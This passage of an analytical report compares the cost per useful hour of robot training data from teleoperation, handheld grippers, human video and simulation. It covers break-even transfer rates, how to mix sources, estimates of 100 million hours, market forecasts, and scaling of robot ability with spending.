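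The planar-pushing study described earlier suggests that the ratio of eight also depends on how much real data a laboratory already has. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* argues for mixing simulated and real data because a model trained only in simulation often needs a lot of human effort before it works on a real robot. That effort can cost more than the few teleoperated demonstrations that simulation was supposed to replace.

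### Seven thousand hours without a robot

Simulation can also supply pretraining data. *InternData-A1* contains 630,000 simulated trajectories totaling 7,433 hours. It covers four types of robot, 70 tasks and 227 scenes, including some with cloth and liquids. A model pretrained on it did about as well as one pretrained on the private real-robot dataset used for Physical Intelligence's π0, which preceded π0.5. The experiment compared whole datasets, so it doesn't give a transfer rate per hour. But if eight simulated hours were always worth only one real hour, 7,433 of them could hardly have matched a large real dataset, so the rate for pretraining is probably much better than the rate for teaching a specific task.

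In a later model from the same line of work, the simulated dataset makes up 64% of the pretraining samples, alongside real robot data and human video (*InternVLA-A1*, 2026). The improved pipeline generates 209.7 hours of data a day on eight RTX 4090s, so an hour of data takes about 55 minutes of GPU time and costs 0.92 dollars (6.1 yuan). At that speed, producing all of InternData-A1 would take 35 days and cost about 6,800 dollars (46,000 yuan). The same number of teleoperated hours would cost 0.55 to 1.1 million dollars (3.7 to 7.4 million yuan) at Chinese selling prices.

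At eight simulated hours per real hour, a useful hour of data for teaching a specific task costs about 49 yuan (7.30 dollars) in GPU time. A useful hour at AgiBot's busy station costs 740 to 890 yuan by the higher estimate and 263 to 317 yuan by the lower one.

### What it costs to build the scene

The 49 yuan doesn't include anyone's work on scenes, objects or task code. If preparing a new task takes an engineer a 40-hour week at 100 yuan (15 dollars) an hour, that adds 4,000 yuan (597 dollars). Simulation then becomes cheaper than AgiBot's station after about five or six useful hours of data at the higher estimate for teleoperation, or after 15 to 19 at the lower one. A single task rarely needs that much data, so for one job on one robot, a week of engineering would usually cost more than teleoperating the robot. The teleoperation sets for individual tasks in HiFi-UMI, SimHum and Real2Sem2Real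 took about two to seven hours.

This cost still matters for a dataset as large as InternData-A1. At a week per task, its 70 tasks would cost 280,000 yuan (42,000 dollars), six times as much as the GPU time. Dividing that by the dataset's 7,433 hours and then by the transfer rate of 0.125 adds about 300 yuan to each useful hour, for a total of about 350 yuan (52 dollars). That is well below the higher estimate for teleoperation but above the lower one. The producer could lower the average by generating more data from the same tasks, though the mug experiment suggests that repeating the same objects soon stops helping.

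The week of engineering time is a guess, and software is taking over more of the work. *Scaling sim to real learning for robot manipulation* (Wang, 2026) uses generative models to create tasks, objects, scenes and training rewards with little human effort. Other teams have AI agents rebuild a recorded scene in a simulator, which often takes up to an hour per scene and yields only that scene, according to *Real2Sem2Real*. An hour of an agent's time still costs far less than a week of an engineer's. If preparation took an engineer two hours instead of 40, it would add only about 15 yuan (2.20 dollars) to each useful hour of InternData-A1.

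The main uncertainty in the cost of simulation is therefore how much human work remains. Real2Sem2Real's minute of human time covers filming and scanning, but a user also has to arrange the robot and table in a viewer, measure the objects, and photograph or find the cousins. Teleoperating 150 demonstrations takes about two hours, so the method saves labour on that task only if all of this work, along with any troubleshooting, takes less time. Much of the scene already exists for the second and third tasks on the same table.

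### Contacts a simulator gets wrong

Simulation's running costs are low enough that its data can transfer poorly to real robots and still cost less than teleoperation. At 6.1 yuan per simulated hour, the GPU cost would match the lower teleoperation estimate only if it took about 43 simulated hours to replace one real hour, and the higher estimate only if it took about 120. Slightly wrong friction or slightly artificial lighting usually won't push the ratio that high.

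The transfer rate can fall to zero or below, however, if the simulator misrepresents the decisive moment of a task. If the simulated plug slides into its socket without resistance, the robot won't learn from a million episodes what to do when the real plug jams. Shaip gives the examples of damp soap and foam packaging, because simulators don't reproduce their friction and softness well.

Real2Sem2Real's coffee-machine task, in which a robot puts a mug on a tray, suggests that realistic images can matter more than realistic contact. The team generated the same 2,000 episodes in two simulators. IsaacSim renders realistic images but moves the mug with the gripper without simulating the grasp. MuJoCo simulates the grasp and release, but its images look less realistic. The robot succeeded 90% of the time after training on IsaacSim's episodes and 62% after training on MuJoCo's.

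The method probably wouldn't achieve the same result when screwing on a lid. It handles only rigid objects, and *Real2Sem2Real* lists contact-heavy tasks as a limitation. Fang and colleagues likewise found that SimHum's remaining failures came mostly from coordinating the two arms and timing contact precisely, and much less often from recognising the scene.

A laboratory can respond by using simulation for the reach and real data for the contact. Wang trains robots in simulation, then adapts them with a limited amount of real data, including signals that exist only in the real world. One test case is helping a person get dressed, where the robot has to manage both cloth and a moving body. In such a task, the few real hours may affect the robot's safety more than the thousands of simulated ones, so the price of a real hour matters much less than whether the real data includes the contacts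 the simulator missed.

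## The methods compared on one scale

The cost of simulation depends largely on who prepares the scenes, and a coding agent can now do much of that work. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a written request and one short recording of a real robot in its workspace. The agent rebuilt the workspace in a simulator and wrote a program to perform the task. A separate agent wrote the test of success, which the first agent couldn't read. A video model then redrew the simulated images to look like footage from the robot's own cameras.

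The agents prepared each task for about 175 yuan (26 dollars), compared with the 4,000 yuan assumed earlier for an engineer's week. Simulating, redrawing and checking the episodes brought the total to about 720 yuan (107 dollars) for an hour of data. The team describes its data as slightly cheaper than teleoperation, for which it had a Chinese quote of 800 yuan (119 dollars) an hour.

Per useful hour, the simulated data was probably more expensive. The team trained π0.5 on 100 episodes per task from each source. In the original scene, the robot succeeded in 93 of 100 trials with simulated data and 84 with teleoperation. But the simulated episodes averaged about 36 seconds, while the teleoperated ones lasted 11 to 28 seconds, depending on the task. An hour of simulated data was therefore as useful as about 0.4 to 0.7 hours of teleoperation, or more if its higher success rate wasn't due to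 chance. At that rate, a useful hour of simulated data costs 1,000 to 1,800 yuan (150 to 270 dollars).

When the team changed the tablecloth and the colour of the light, the simulated data led to 87 successes in 100 trials, against 46 for the teleoperation data. The simulated data included many surfaces and kinds of lighting, while all the teleoperation data came from one scene. The simulated data could easily be worth its price for a robot that has to cope with such changes.

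### Useful hours by source and stage

The table compares this result with the earlier cases, using Chinese costs. "One task" means adapting one robot to one task. An empty cell means the study didn't measure the value.

An hour of RoboTryOn data costs about 650 yuan, of which about 30 is for filming and 620 for computing. The pretraining rate for simulation is a new estimate. InternData-A1's 7,433 simulated hours worked about as well as π0's private dataset, which *HumanScale* puts at more than 10,000 hours, so a simulated hour was worth about 1.3 real ones. This rate could be far too high, because a smaller real dataset might have worked just as well.

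| Source | Stage | Per usable hour | Transfer rate | Per useful hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, AgiBot's busy station | One task | 263–890 yuan ($39–133), cost | 1 by definition | 263–890 yuan ($39–133) | One reporter's count of clips |
| Handheld gripper, HiFi-UMI | One task | 62–109 yuan ($9–16), cost | 0.3 | 210–360 yuan ($31–54) | 960 robot trials, but only one size of teleoperation set |
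| Human demonstrations, RoboTryOn | One task | 650 yuan ($97), cost | 0.75–1 | 650–870 yuan ($97–130) | 112 trials per version |
| Human demonstrations, DUET | One task | | At least 0.5 | | Lower limit only |
| Ordinary simulation | One task | 6–44 yuan ($0.90–6.50), cost | 0.125 | 49–350 yuan ($7–52) | Few tasks, and a guess at the engineering |
| Simulation with redrawn images, DataFarm | One task | 720 yuan ($107), cost | 0.4–0.7 | 1,000–1,800 yuan ($150–270) | 100 trials per version in each scene, one robot |
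| Head-camera video, against pooled robot data | Pretraining | 100–300 yuan ($15–45), price | 3.3 | 30–90 yuan ($4.50–14) | Prediction error only |
| Head-camera video, against the target robot's own data | Pretraining | 100–300 yuan ($15–45), price | At most 0.4 | At least 250–750 yuan ($37–112) | Combines two unrelated studies |
| Ordinary simulation | Pretraining | 44 yuan ($6.50), cost | 1.3 | 34 yuan ($5) | Compares whole datasets |
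| Handheld gripper | Pretraining | 62–109 yuan ($9–16), cost | | | Large gains, no comparison with teleoperation |

For one task in China, ordinary simulation and handheld grippers are the cheapest, followed by teleoperation, RoboTryOn and DataFarm. The ranges for grippers and teleoperation overlap, so their order could easily be wrong. Simulation ranks first only for tasks whose physical contacts it simulates roughly correctly.

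At American wages, the ranking shifts in favour of methods that rely on computing. A useful hour from RoboTryOn would cost about 140 to 195 dollars, and one from DataFarm would still cost 150 to 270. Zhang and colleagues put American teleoperation at 290 dollars in labour alone, or 190 to 520 under other assumptions. They had an AI model make that estimate, partly from Robotics Center's figures, so its agreement with the earlier estimate of 175 to 535 dollars isn't independent evidence.

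For broad pretraining, simulation and human video both look far cheaper than pooled robot data, which costs 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. Human video loses this advantage when compared with data from the target robot itself. Handheld grippers can't be ranked without a transfer rate, but companies are already using them at scale. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of gripper recordings.

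### The break-even rule

Suppose a usable hour from some source costs c and has a transfer rate r. A useful hour from that source then costs c / r. If a usable hour of teleoperation costs c_T, the other source is cheaper when c / r < c_T, which means:

r > c / c_T

If human video costs 200 yuan an hour and teleoperation costs 800, video is better value only if an hour of it is as useful for training as more than a quarter of an hour of teleoperation. The table gives this break-even rate for four estimates of what teleoperation costs.

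| Other source, per usable hour | Teleoperation at its selling price, 500–1,000 yuan | Busy station, 740–890 yuan | Busy station with 30-second clips, 263–317 yuan | Whole factory, 3,600–4,700 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human video at its selling price, 100–300 yuan | 0.1–0.6 | 0.11–0.41 | 0.32–1.14 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Human video with full processing, 600–800 yuan | 0.6–1.6 | 0.67–1.08 | 1.9–3.0 | 0.13–0.22 |
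| Handheld gripper at producer's cost, 62–109 yuan | 0.06–0.22 | 0.07–0.15 | 0.20–0.41 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Ordinary simulation with scene work, 44 yuan | 0.04–0.09 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.01 |

A company that buys all its data should use the first column of rates, while one that runs its own robots should use the column closest to its costs.

The rule also works with person-hours in place of prices. If both kinds of work pay the same, then based on the collection times Fan and colleagues measured, a human demonstration must be worth at least 0.39 of a teleoperated one for picking and placing, but only 0.19 for folding clothes. The requirement is much lower when the operator is untrained. In *HumanoidUMI* (2026), a novice had ten minutes to record demonstrations of a humanoid task, walking with a coffee and delivering it. The novice made 61 valid demonstrations without the robot and one by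 teleoperation.

A source with a one-time preparation cost of F is cheaper than teleoperation only if the buyer needs more than F / (c_T − c / r) useful hours. The automatic system in *SUN* (2026) first trains a controller for each task, then uses it to generate demonstrations. With teleoperators paid 7.25 dollars an hour, the system broke even after 16 to 57 demonstrations, or 35 on average. Nearly all of its cost is in the training, so doubling the wage would roughly halve the break-even number. That number would be about 73 at AgiBot operators' pay and about seven at the American employment cost. These figures assume that each generated demonstration is as useful as a teleoperated one.

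### The number that can reverse the order

The amount of data a robot produces in a day matters more than any other uncertain number. Varying it changes the cost of teleoperation from 263 yuan to 4,700, a factor of almost 18. Even fully processed video needs a rate of only about 0.2 to break even when teleoperation costs 4,700 yuan, but at least 1.9 when it costs 263. HiFi-UMI's measured rate of 0.3 is in the middle of the break-even range for grippers.

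Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for the lower costs. Their operators spent 36 to 65 seconds on each episode, including resets and pauses, to record 11 to 28 seconds of data. If a quarter of the episodes are unusable, as they assume, each hour of work yields 0.23 to 0.32 hours of usable data. With AgiBot's robot and wages, a usable hour would then cost 175 to 255 yuan (26 to 38 dollars). Operators recording 100 episodes in a row in a laboratory probably work faster than factory operators do over a full day, but these figures suggest that 263 yuan is achievable.

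The amount of processing also matters, since it accounts for most of the difference between video at 100 yuan and video at 800. In pretraining, the choice of robot data for comparison matters too.

Scene preparation is the most uncertain cost of simulation. If agents could prepare InternData-A1's tasks at DataFarm's cost, the cost of a useful hour for one task would fall from about 350 yuan to about 60 yuan (9 dollars). Ordinary simulation would then be cheaper than teleoperation at every cost in the table, provided the transfer rate stayed at 0.125.

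### Why a mix can beat the cheapest source

Buying only the cheapest source in the ranking would usually be a mistake, because each extra hour from a source tends to add less than the one before, and some sources are more useful together.

Let P be the robot's success rate and h_i the number of hours bought from source i, at a cost of c_i each. In the best mix, the last yuan spent on each source improves P by the same amount:

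(∂P/∂h_i) / c_i = (∂P/∂h_T) / c_T

The subscript T stands for teleoperation, and ∂P/∂h_i is the improvement from one more hour of source i. If another yuan spent on video improved the robot more than another yuan spent on teleoperation, the buyer could improve the robot further without spending more by moving money from teleoperation to video.

The transfer rate of the next hour is (∂P/∂h_i) / (∂P/∂h_T), so in the best mix it equals the break-even rate, c_i / c_T. A buyer should therefore keep buying hours from a source only while the transfer rate of its next hour exceeds the break-even rate.

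In the eight-hour comparison by Fang and colleagues, the value of human demonstrations depended on whether the training data also included simulation. Without simulation, spending half of the time on human demonstrations instead of teleoperation lowered success by five percentage points, or one trial in 20. With simulation, the same change raised success by 35 points, because each source made up for what the other lacked.

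In RoboTryOn, 50 human videos per task raised success by 16 points when added to 50 other human videos, and by 24 points when added to 50 teleoperated episodes. The difference could be chance, but it also suggests that human video helps more when combined with teleoperation.

A single average transfer rate shows none of this. The rate of 3.3 for human video comes from *HumanScale*'s seen tasks. On its unseen tasks, 100 hours of video gave a lower error than 5,000 hours of robot data, which implies a rate above 50 for the same models and data. An average also overstates the value of another hour of data to a company that already has thousands.

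### Published attempts at the same comparison

Many researchers arrange the sources in a pyramid, an image that goes back at least to a 2024 talk listed as UT Austin's, *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*. Ye and colleagues order the five layers of their pyramid by how easily each source can grow and how closely it matches a robot. From top to bottom, the layers are robot data, gripper data, human video, simulation and general web data.

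The measured rates for single tasks partly fit that order, with teleoperation at 1, grippers at 0.3 and simulation at 0.125. RoboTryOn's human demonstrations don't fit because software had already translated them into robot episodes, which raised their rate to nearly 1. In pretraining, the order of human video and pooled robot data is reversed. The pyramid contains no prices, so a buyer can't use it to decide where to spend additional money. Ye and colleagues list the choice of mixture as an open problem.

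Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* (2026) comes closer to a buyer's question by considering which mixture of sources reaches the reliability a task requires at the lowest cost. It puts teleoperation at more than 100 dollars an hour, which is close to the Chinese quote but well below the American labour estimate. It also reports that laboratories expect to keep using teleoperation, perhaps mostly in post-training. Wing is a venture capital firm and invites robotics founders to contact it, so it has an interest in the companies that sell these data and tools.

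Nathan Yan argues in *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* (2026) that teleoperation repeats a narrow list of tasks in similar places, whereas a thousand workers with cameras record far more varied situations. This is a good argument about pretraining, and *HumanScale*'s results on unseen tasks support it, though equally varied robot data might work just as well.

Yan's case is weaker for post-training. Yan concedes that teleoperation is most valuable there, but expects motion sensors, touch sensors and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to replace it. The main example, GEN-1, still uses about an hour of robot data per task, so it only supports buying fewer robot hours. The essay gives no costs and doesn't state Yan's affiliation.

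In Praxis Currents' *Moneyball for Physical AI*, Animesh Garg proposes the same condition for the best mix as the one above, an equal return on the last dollar spent on each source. Garg represents what a model has learned about task j as:

D_j = Σ_i w_ij g_i(n_i)

Here n_i is the amount of data from source i, g_i is a curve that flattens as the data grows, and w_ij is how well that source transfers to task j. A transfer rate therefore varies between tasks and falls as the amount of data grows. This also supports Garg's advice to stop collecting demonstrations of a task once its learning curve flattens, then spend the rest of the money on new tasks. The laboratory results on grippers, where performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, are consistent with that advice.

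The formula adds the sources together, so having more of one never makes another more valuable. That doesn't fit Fang and colleagues' result, in which simulation made human demonstrations much more useful. Garg treats video without action labels separately and lets it make other data more effective, but this exception doesn't cover Fang and colleagues' human demonstrations, which had labels for the hand movements. The essay contains no prices or measured transfer rates, so a buyer would have to supply every number in the formula.

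Garg warns that suppliers favour measures that make their own product look valuable, and that teleoperation companies earn more by selling more hours, whether or not those hours are new. The essay doesn't state Garg's own commercial interests. The same warning applies to some of the evidence for alternatives to teleoperation. The company RLWRLD supported RoboTryOn. NVIDIA employs part of the DataFarm team and sells the GPUs that such methods need. Several members of the DataFarm team also worked on *HumanScale*, so some of the strongest results against teleoperation come from overlapping groups.

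### The case for teleoperation

For a single task, replacing teleoperation can't save much money. HiFi-UMI's teleoperation sets took three to seven hours per task, which would cost 1,500 to 7,000 yuan (224 to 1,044 dollars) at Chinese selling prices, so even free data that worked as well could save no more than that. A week of an engineer's time to get another source working would cost 4,000 yuan, and that source might still fail or make the robot worse, as badly processed videos did in *Hand2Robot*.

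A little robot data can also make the other data usable, as it did in *UniDex* and *DexRoam*. Five demonstrations per task more than doubled GR00T 2's success rate. The first few minutes of teleoperation can therefore be worth far more than their share of the hours suggests. They also record how the real gripper behaves when it touches the object.

This argument is strongest for the first hours on a new robot or task. It doesn't justify the thousandth hour in the same mock kitchen, where a robot has little new to learn. To compete with human video in pretraining, a teleoperation company would probably have to record in thousands of different places. Moving robots between them would raise the cost of each hour, and the company would lose much of the efficiency of a busy station.

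## How fast money can buy robot ability

Recording in thousands of different places takes money, and robotics companies now have a lot of it. To forecast what that money can achieve, we need to know the price per hour, how many hours a capable robot requires, and how long it takes to collect them. So far, we know only the rough price.

### The bill for 100 million hours

Yao, the head of Mifeng, estimates that robots need about 100 million hours of data to reach general ability like that of GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, which reports the estimate, points out that Yao has a commercial interest in the shortage, because Mifeng sells data and collection equipment. The table shows what 100 million usable hours would cost by each method.

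| Source | Per usable hour | 100 million hours | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation, with scene work | 44 yuan | 4.4 billion yuan ($0.7 billion) | Producer's cost |
| Handheld gripper | 62–109 yuan | 6–11 billion yuan ($0.9–1.6 billion) | Producer's cost |
| Human video | 100–300 yuan | 10–30 billion yuan ($1.5–4.5 billion) | Buyer's price |
| Human video with full processing | 600–800 yuan | 60–80 billion yuan ($9–12 billion) | Producer's cost |
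| Teleoperation | 500–1,000 yuan | 50–100 billion yuan ($7.5–15 billion) | Buyer's price |
| Teleoperation at AgiBot's whole-factory rate | 3,600–4,700 yuan | 360–470 billion yuan ($54–70 billion) | Producer's cost |

The industry could afford most of this. Investors put 93.5 billion yuan (13.8 billion dollars at the time) into Chinese companies working on AI-powered robots in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). That is three to nine times the price of the human video, though the companies also have to pay for robots and engineers. *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure alone has committed a billion dollars to collecting data, which would buy 22 to 67 million hours of human video at Chinese selling prices.

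The teleoperation price is the least likely to stay this low for an order of 100 million hours. If AgiBot's whole-factory rate is typical, producers lose thousands of yuan on every hour they sell, and nobody could subsidise that loss across the whole order.

The cost also depends on which kind of hour Yao means. If Yao means an hour of teleoperation on the buyer's own robot, the buyer would need 250 million hours of human video at a transfer rate of 0.4, costing 25 to 75 billion yuan (3.7 to 11.2 billion dollars). If Yao means an hour of pooled robot data, and the rate of 3.3 holds, 30 million hours of video would be enough, costing 3 to 9 billion yuan (0.4 to 1.3 billion dollars).

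### Where the number comes from

Other estimates are much lower. The broker Guojin Securities cites an industry conference's estimate that usable physical intelligence needs at least 10 million hours of data, according to a summary of its report in Zhitong Finance's *Guojin Securities*. The conference equated GPT-3's training text with about 11 million hours of robot data. The broker thinks the real requirement is far above 10 million hours.

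Converting tokens into hours of robot data is close to arbitrary, because the result depends on how many tokens represent each second. Potter gives GPT-3's training data as about 300 billion tokens, so 11 million hours implies 7.6 tokens per second of robot data. At 76 tokens per second, the same total would take 1.1 million hours, and neither figure measures how much a robot would learn.

At a round table reported in Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), Peng Pai, co-founder of a company that makes street-cleaning robots, said that many of the industry's data targets come from converting language-model tokens into hours, and that nobody can yet verify or refute them. Zheng Yujing, who runs the technology side of a robot-data company, estimated that robots would need at least 100,000 to a million hours of data to learn to handle objects. Dyna Robotics has trained on a million hours and NVIDIA on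 400,000, but their robots still fail many of the tasks in the companies' own tests, so the lower end of Zheng's range looks too low for general ability.

The estimates therefore range from 100,000 to 100 million hours. At the selling prices of human video, that would cost between 10 million yuan (1.5 million dollars) and 30 billion yuan (4.5 billion dollars). Uncertainty about wages or yields changes the cost by a far smaller factor.

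### Robots and people

Suppose 100 million hours of teleoperation really are needed and the money is available. The table shows how many robots would have to record every day for a year to produce those hours, at AgiBot's estimated outputs, and what the robots would cost at the average price of Leju's humanoid.

| Usable minutes per robot per day | Robots needed for a year | Cost of buying them |
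|---|---|---|
| 100 (busy station, 30-second clips) | 164,000 | 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) |
| 36 (busy station) | 460,000 | 141 billion yuan ($21 billion) |
| 6.6 (whole factory) | 2.5 million | 767 billion yuan ($114 billion) |

Collecting the data quickly is expensive. If each robot yields 36 minutes of data a day, a buyer who can wait three years needs about 152,000 robots, which cost 47 billion yuan (7 billion dollars) and are worn out by the end. A buyer who wants to finish in one year needs three times as many, and those robots will still be usable afterwards. If the buyer has no other use for them, saving two years costs an extra 94 billion yuan (14 billion dollars).

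The 460,000 robots don't exist yet either. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports sales of 36,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, of which only 6,000 were full-size embodied intelligent models. At 12,000 full-size models a year, selling that many would take 38 years. If annual sales doubled every year, the total would pass 460,000 in the sixth year. A pair of arms on a table can also collect data and is far easier to build, so the shortage of humanoids would delay a determined buyer by less than these figures suggest.

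Each robot also needs an operator, so an hour of robot data takes an hour of human work. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* argues that more money can't lower this ratio, but the ratio mainly limits how cheap an hour can become. A rich buyer can get the hours sooner by hiring more operators at once, as long as there are robots for them to drive.

Human video has no such bottleneck. JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, plans to collect 5 million hours of it in one year and more than 10 million in two, along with a million hours of data from robots. Huanqiu reports that the company will draw on over 100,000 of its staff and up to 500,000 other people. More than 100,000 of the participants are to come from Suqian, a city in eastern China where JD.com has set up what Rest of World calls a "data collection neighborhood".

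Collecting ten million hours of video from 600,000 people would take only about 17 hours each, or ten minutes a week for two years. The video would be worth 1 to 3 billion yuan (149 to 447 million dollars) at the Chinese selling price, and paying the collectors 20 yuan an hour would cost 200 million yuan (30 million dollars). Spreading the hours across so many people may be the best part of the plan. AgiBot World averages 28 hours per scene and HiFi-UMI about 42, so 17 hours per person, many of them in different homes and workplaces, should give a robot more to learn from. The million robot hours may be harder to collect. They would require about 2,300 robots working every day for two years if each produced 36 minutes of data a day, or 12,500 if each produced 6.6 minutes.

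Full-time collectors could go much faster. Lian He of Lightwheel told the Huxiu round table that a skilled collector works eight to ten hours a day and gets usable video from a third to a half of that time. Over 250 working days, 80,000 to 150,000 such collectors would produce 100 million hours. JD.com hopes to involve many more people than that. At their present rate of 43,200 hours a day, Figure's contributors would upload 100 million hours of raw video in a little over six years.

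Simulation is even faster. At the speed reported for InternData-A1's improved pipeline, 10,500 consumer graphics cards would generate 100 million hours of data in a year, and the GPU time would cost about 620 million yuan (92 million dollars). Few of those hours would be useful unless people or AI agents also built many new scenes and tasks.

### What ten times the budget buys

For human video, then, a company with money can get the hours within a few years. How much ability they bring is harder to say. In the experiments with human video, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the hours. If S is the total spent on data and p the price of a usable hour, the buyer has S / p hours, and the robot's score P is:

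P = a + b log₁₀(S / p)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in spending adds b points, however much the buyer has already spent. Halving the price p adds as many points as doubling the budget S.

Dyna Robotics' average score on 14 tasks rose by 33 points as the amount of human video increased from 1,000 hours to a million, so b is about 11 points per tenfold increase. The table extends that trend using Chinese selling prices, which may not be what Dyna paid.

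| Hours of human video | Cost at selling prices | Average score on 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1–3 million yuan ($0.15–0.45 million) | 28% |
| 100,000 | 10–30 million yuan ($1.5–4.5 million) | 45% |
| 1 million | 100–300 million yuan ($15–45 million) | 53% |
| 10 million | 1–3 billion yuan ($149–447 million) | 64%, extrapolated |
| 100 million | 10–30 billion yuan ($1.5–4.5 billion) | 75%, extrapolated |

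Even with Yao's 100 million hours, such a robot would score only about 75% on these tasks. If each further step adds eight points, as the latest one did, rather than the average gain, it would reach only 69%. Either forecast could be badly wrong, because both extrapolate from four measurements and performance on a single task can improve suddenly, as it did on the lockbox.

How fast a company's robots improve depends on how fast its data spending grows. A company that doubles its total data spending every year takes 3.3 years to increase it tenfold, and gains about three points a year on Dyna's scale. To get the full gain of a tenfold increase every year, it has to multiply its total spending by ten every year. That is possible when the total is a million dollars, but hardly possible when it is a billion.

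However, the constants can be raised for much less than it costs to buy more hours. On RoboTwin, Ma and colleagues gained about as many points by aligning the coordinates of the hand labels as they would have from ten times as much video, and almost as many by choosing more varied video. A company with a million hours would have to spend another 0.9 to 2.7 billion yuan (134 to 403 million dollars) to increase its data tenfold. Guo Junliang, who leads pretraining at the robotics company Spirit AI, told the round table that the aim is to steepen the scaling law as well as to prove it exists.

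But correcting an error in the coordinates produces a gain only once. A forecast based on better methods assumes that researchers will keep finding gains of that size, and two or three examples don't show how often they will.

Customers also care about reliability, which an average score can hide. Lian said that general pretraining plus a little local data may be enough for some tasks, but that going from 60% success to 99.9%, a 400-fold drop in failures, still takes many difficult examples and feedback from failures. Peng's rule is that a company has enough data for a setting once new data adds less business value than it costs to collect and process. By this rule, a warehouse might stop buying after a few hundred hours, while a company building a general model keeps going.

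### A market forecast and its assumptions

Published forecasts that use the price of data tend to predict the size of the market, not the ability of the robots. Zheshang Securities, another Chinese broker, expects the market for collecting robot training data to grow as follows, according to 易:

| Year | Forecast market |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1 billion yuan ($0.3 billion) |
| 2027 | 19.3 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) |
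| 2030 | 174.1 billion yuan ($26 billion) |

Head-camera video makes up 102.8 billion yuan (15.3 billion dollars) of the 2030 figure. This is the broker's middle scenario, which assumes that demand grows enormously while prices keep falling.

Under these two assumptions, 102.8 billion yuan would buy between 340 million and a billion hours of video in 2030 alone at today's price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour. If the price fell to 50 yuan, the same money would buy about two billion hours, which would take 1.6 to 3.1 million full-time collectors to record at Lian's yields. If video's share of the market were the same in earlier years and growth were steady after 2027, buyers would have paid for at least 120 million hours by the end of 2028. The industry as a whole would then pass Yao's target within about two years, though no single company would necessarily own that much, and many of the hours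 would be near-copies of one another.

If annual spending rises 83-fold, as Zheshang expects, the formula gives about 1.9 tenfold increases in data, or 2.2 if prices also halve. On Dyna's scale, that is a gain of 21 to 24 points. So even with such fast market growth, progress on any fixed set of tasks might be only moderate if methods don't improve.

The starting point is also uncertain. 易 notes that no authoritative statistics exist on actual sales of head-camera data. Maxinsights' 2026 revenue forecast of 250 million dollars equals 80 percent of Zheshang's figure for the whole market that year. Zheshang may be counting only China, or Maxinsights may be too optimistic. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the 83-fold growth comes in 2027, so the forecast can be checked soon.

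### Is data the right thing to buy?

The case for spending on data is that it has worked so far. GR00T 2, EgoScale and DYNA-2 all improved as their developers added human video, and no developer has yet reported a point where more varied video stopped helping altogether. Developers can also buy video now, but they can't be sure that funding research will produce a better training method by next year.

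Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the industry is applying the logic of large language models to robots without enough evidence that the result will work in arbitrary environments. "It's not a super-crazy idea," Fern said. "It's just very unproven." The newer results do little to resolve this doubt, because they show progress on dozens of chosen tasks, mostly in the developers' own laboratories, while an arbitrary kitchen contains thousands of things a robot might get wrong.

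Luo Jianlan, AgiBot's chief scientist, doubts the analogy with LLMs. Cheng's *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs* reports his view that robotics will have to take a different path, and that the main barriers are data standards and real-world deployment. His doubt carries more weight than a rival's would because AgiBot sells robots and founded a data company.

Past forecasts give another reason for caution. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions about household robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Those forecasters had no scaling curves to extrapolate, but even a curve for 14 tasks doesn't show when a robot will be worth having at home.

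### Data as a by-product of work

A robot that already does useful work can record training data without an operator. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Huxiu that companies could pretrain a model on human video, deploy it on different robots and train it further on the data those robots record. About 34,000 robots working eight hours a day would produce 100 million hours of data in a year. Producing as much by teleoperation would take about 460,000 robots, each recording 36 minutes a day. Customers would pay for the working robots' labor, so the data would cost little beyond storage and sorting.

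Most of those hours would be uneventful. Peng gave the example of a street-cleaning robot that might learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road, but a good deal from one plastic bag at a busy market junction. So an hour from the fleet can't be treated as equal to an hour of planned collection. The fleet's advantage is that its data includes the robot's own failures, which human video lacks and operators can only stage.

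Customers won't pay for a robot that can't do the job, so it is hard to get started. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, has tried to get round this by sending a human housekeeper with the robot. A customer in Beijing paid 149 yuan (22 dollars) for a three-hour visit, during which the robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing and another to arrange some shoes, while the housekeeper did most of the chores. The fee of about 50 yuan an hour also has to cover the housekeeper, so the company is still paying for its data. Once robots work well enough to go alone, the cost per hour could fall very quickly, and a forecast based on today's prices would then be much too pessimistic.

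### General models that need little robot data

General-purpose AI models may reduce the number of hours of robot training data needed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 57.1% of tasks on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, and in 69.2% with ten times the budget. The best specialised robot model it lists, FLUX 3 Action, scored 42.9%, and π0.5 scored 28.0%. According to Huxiu, an NVIDIA study got 74.8% from Astra with an agent framework. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version, a larger gain between releases than any purchase of teleoperation data has produced.

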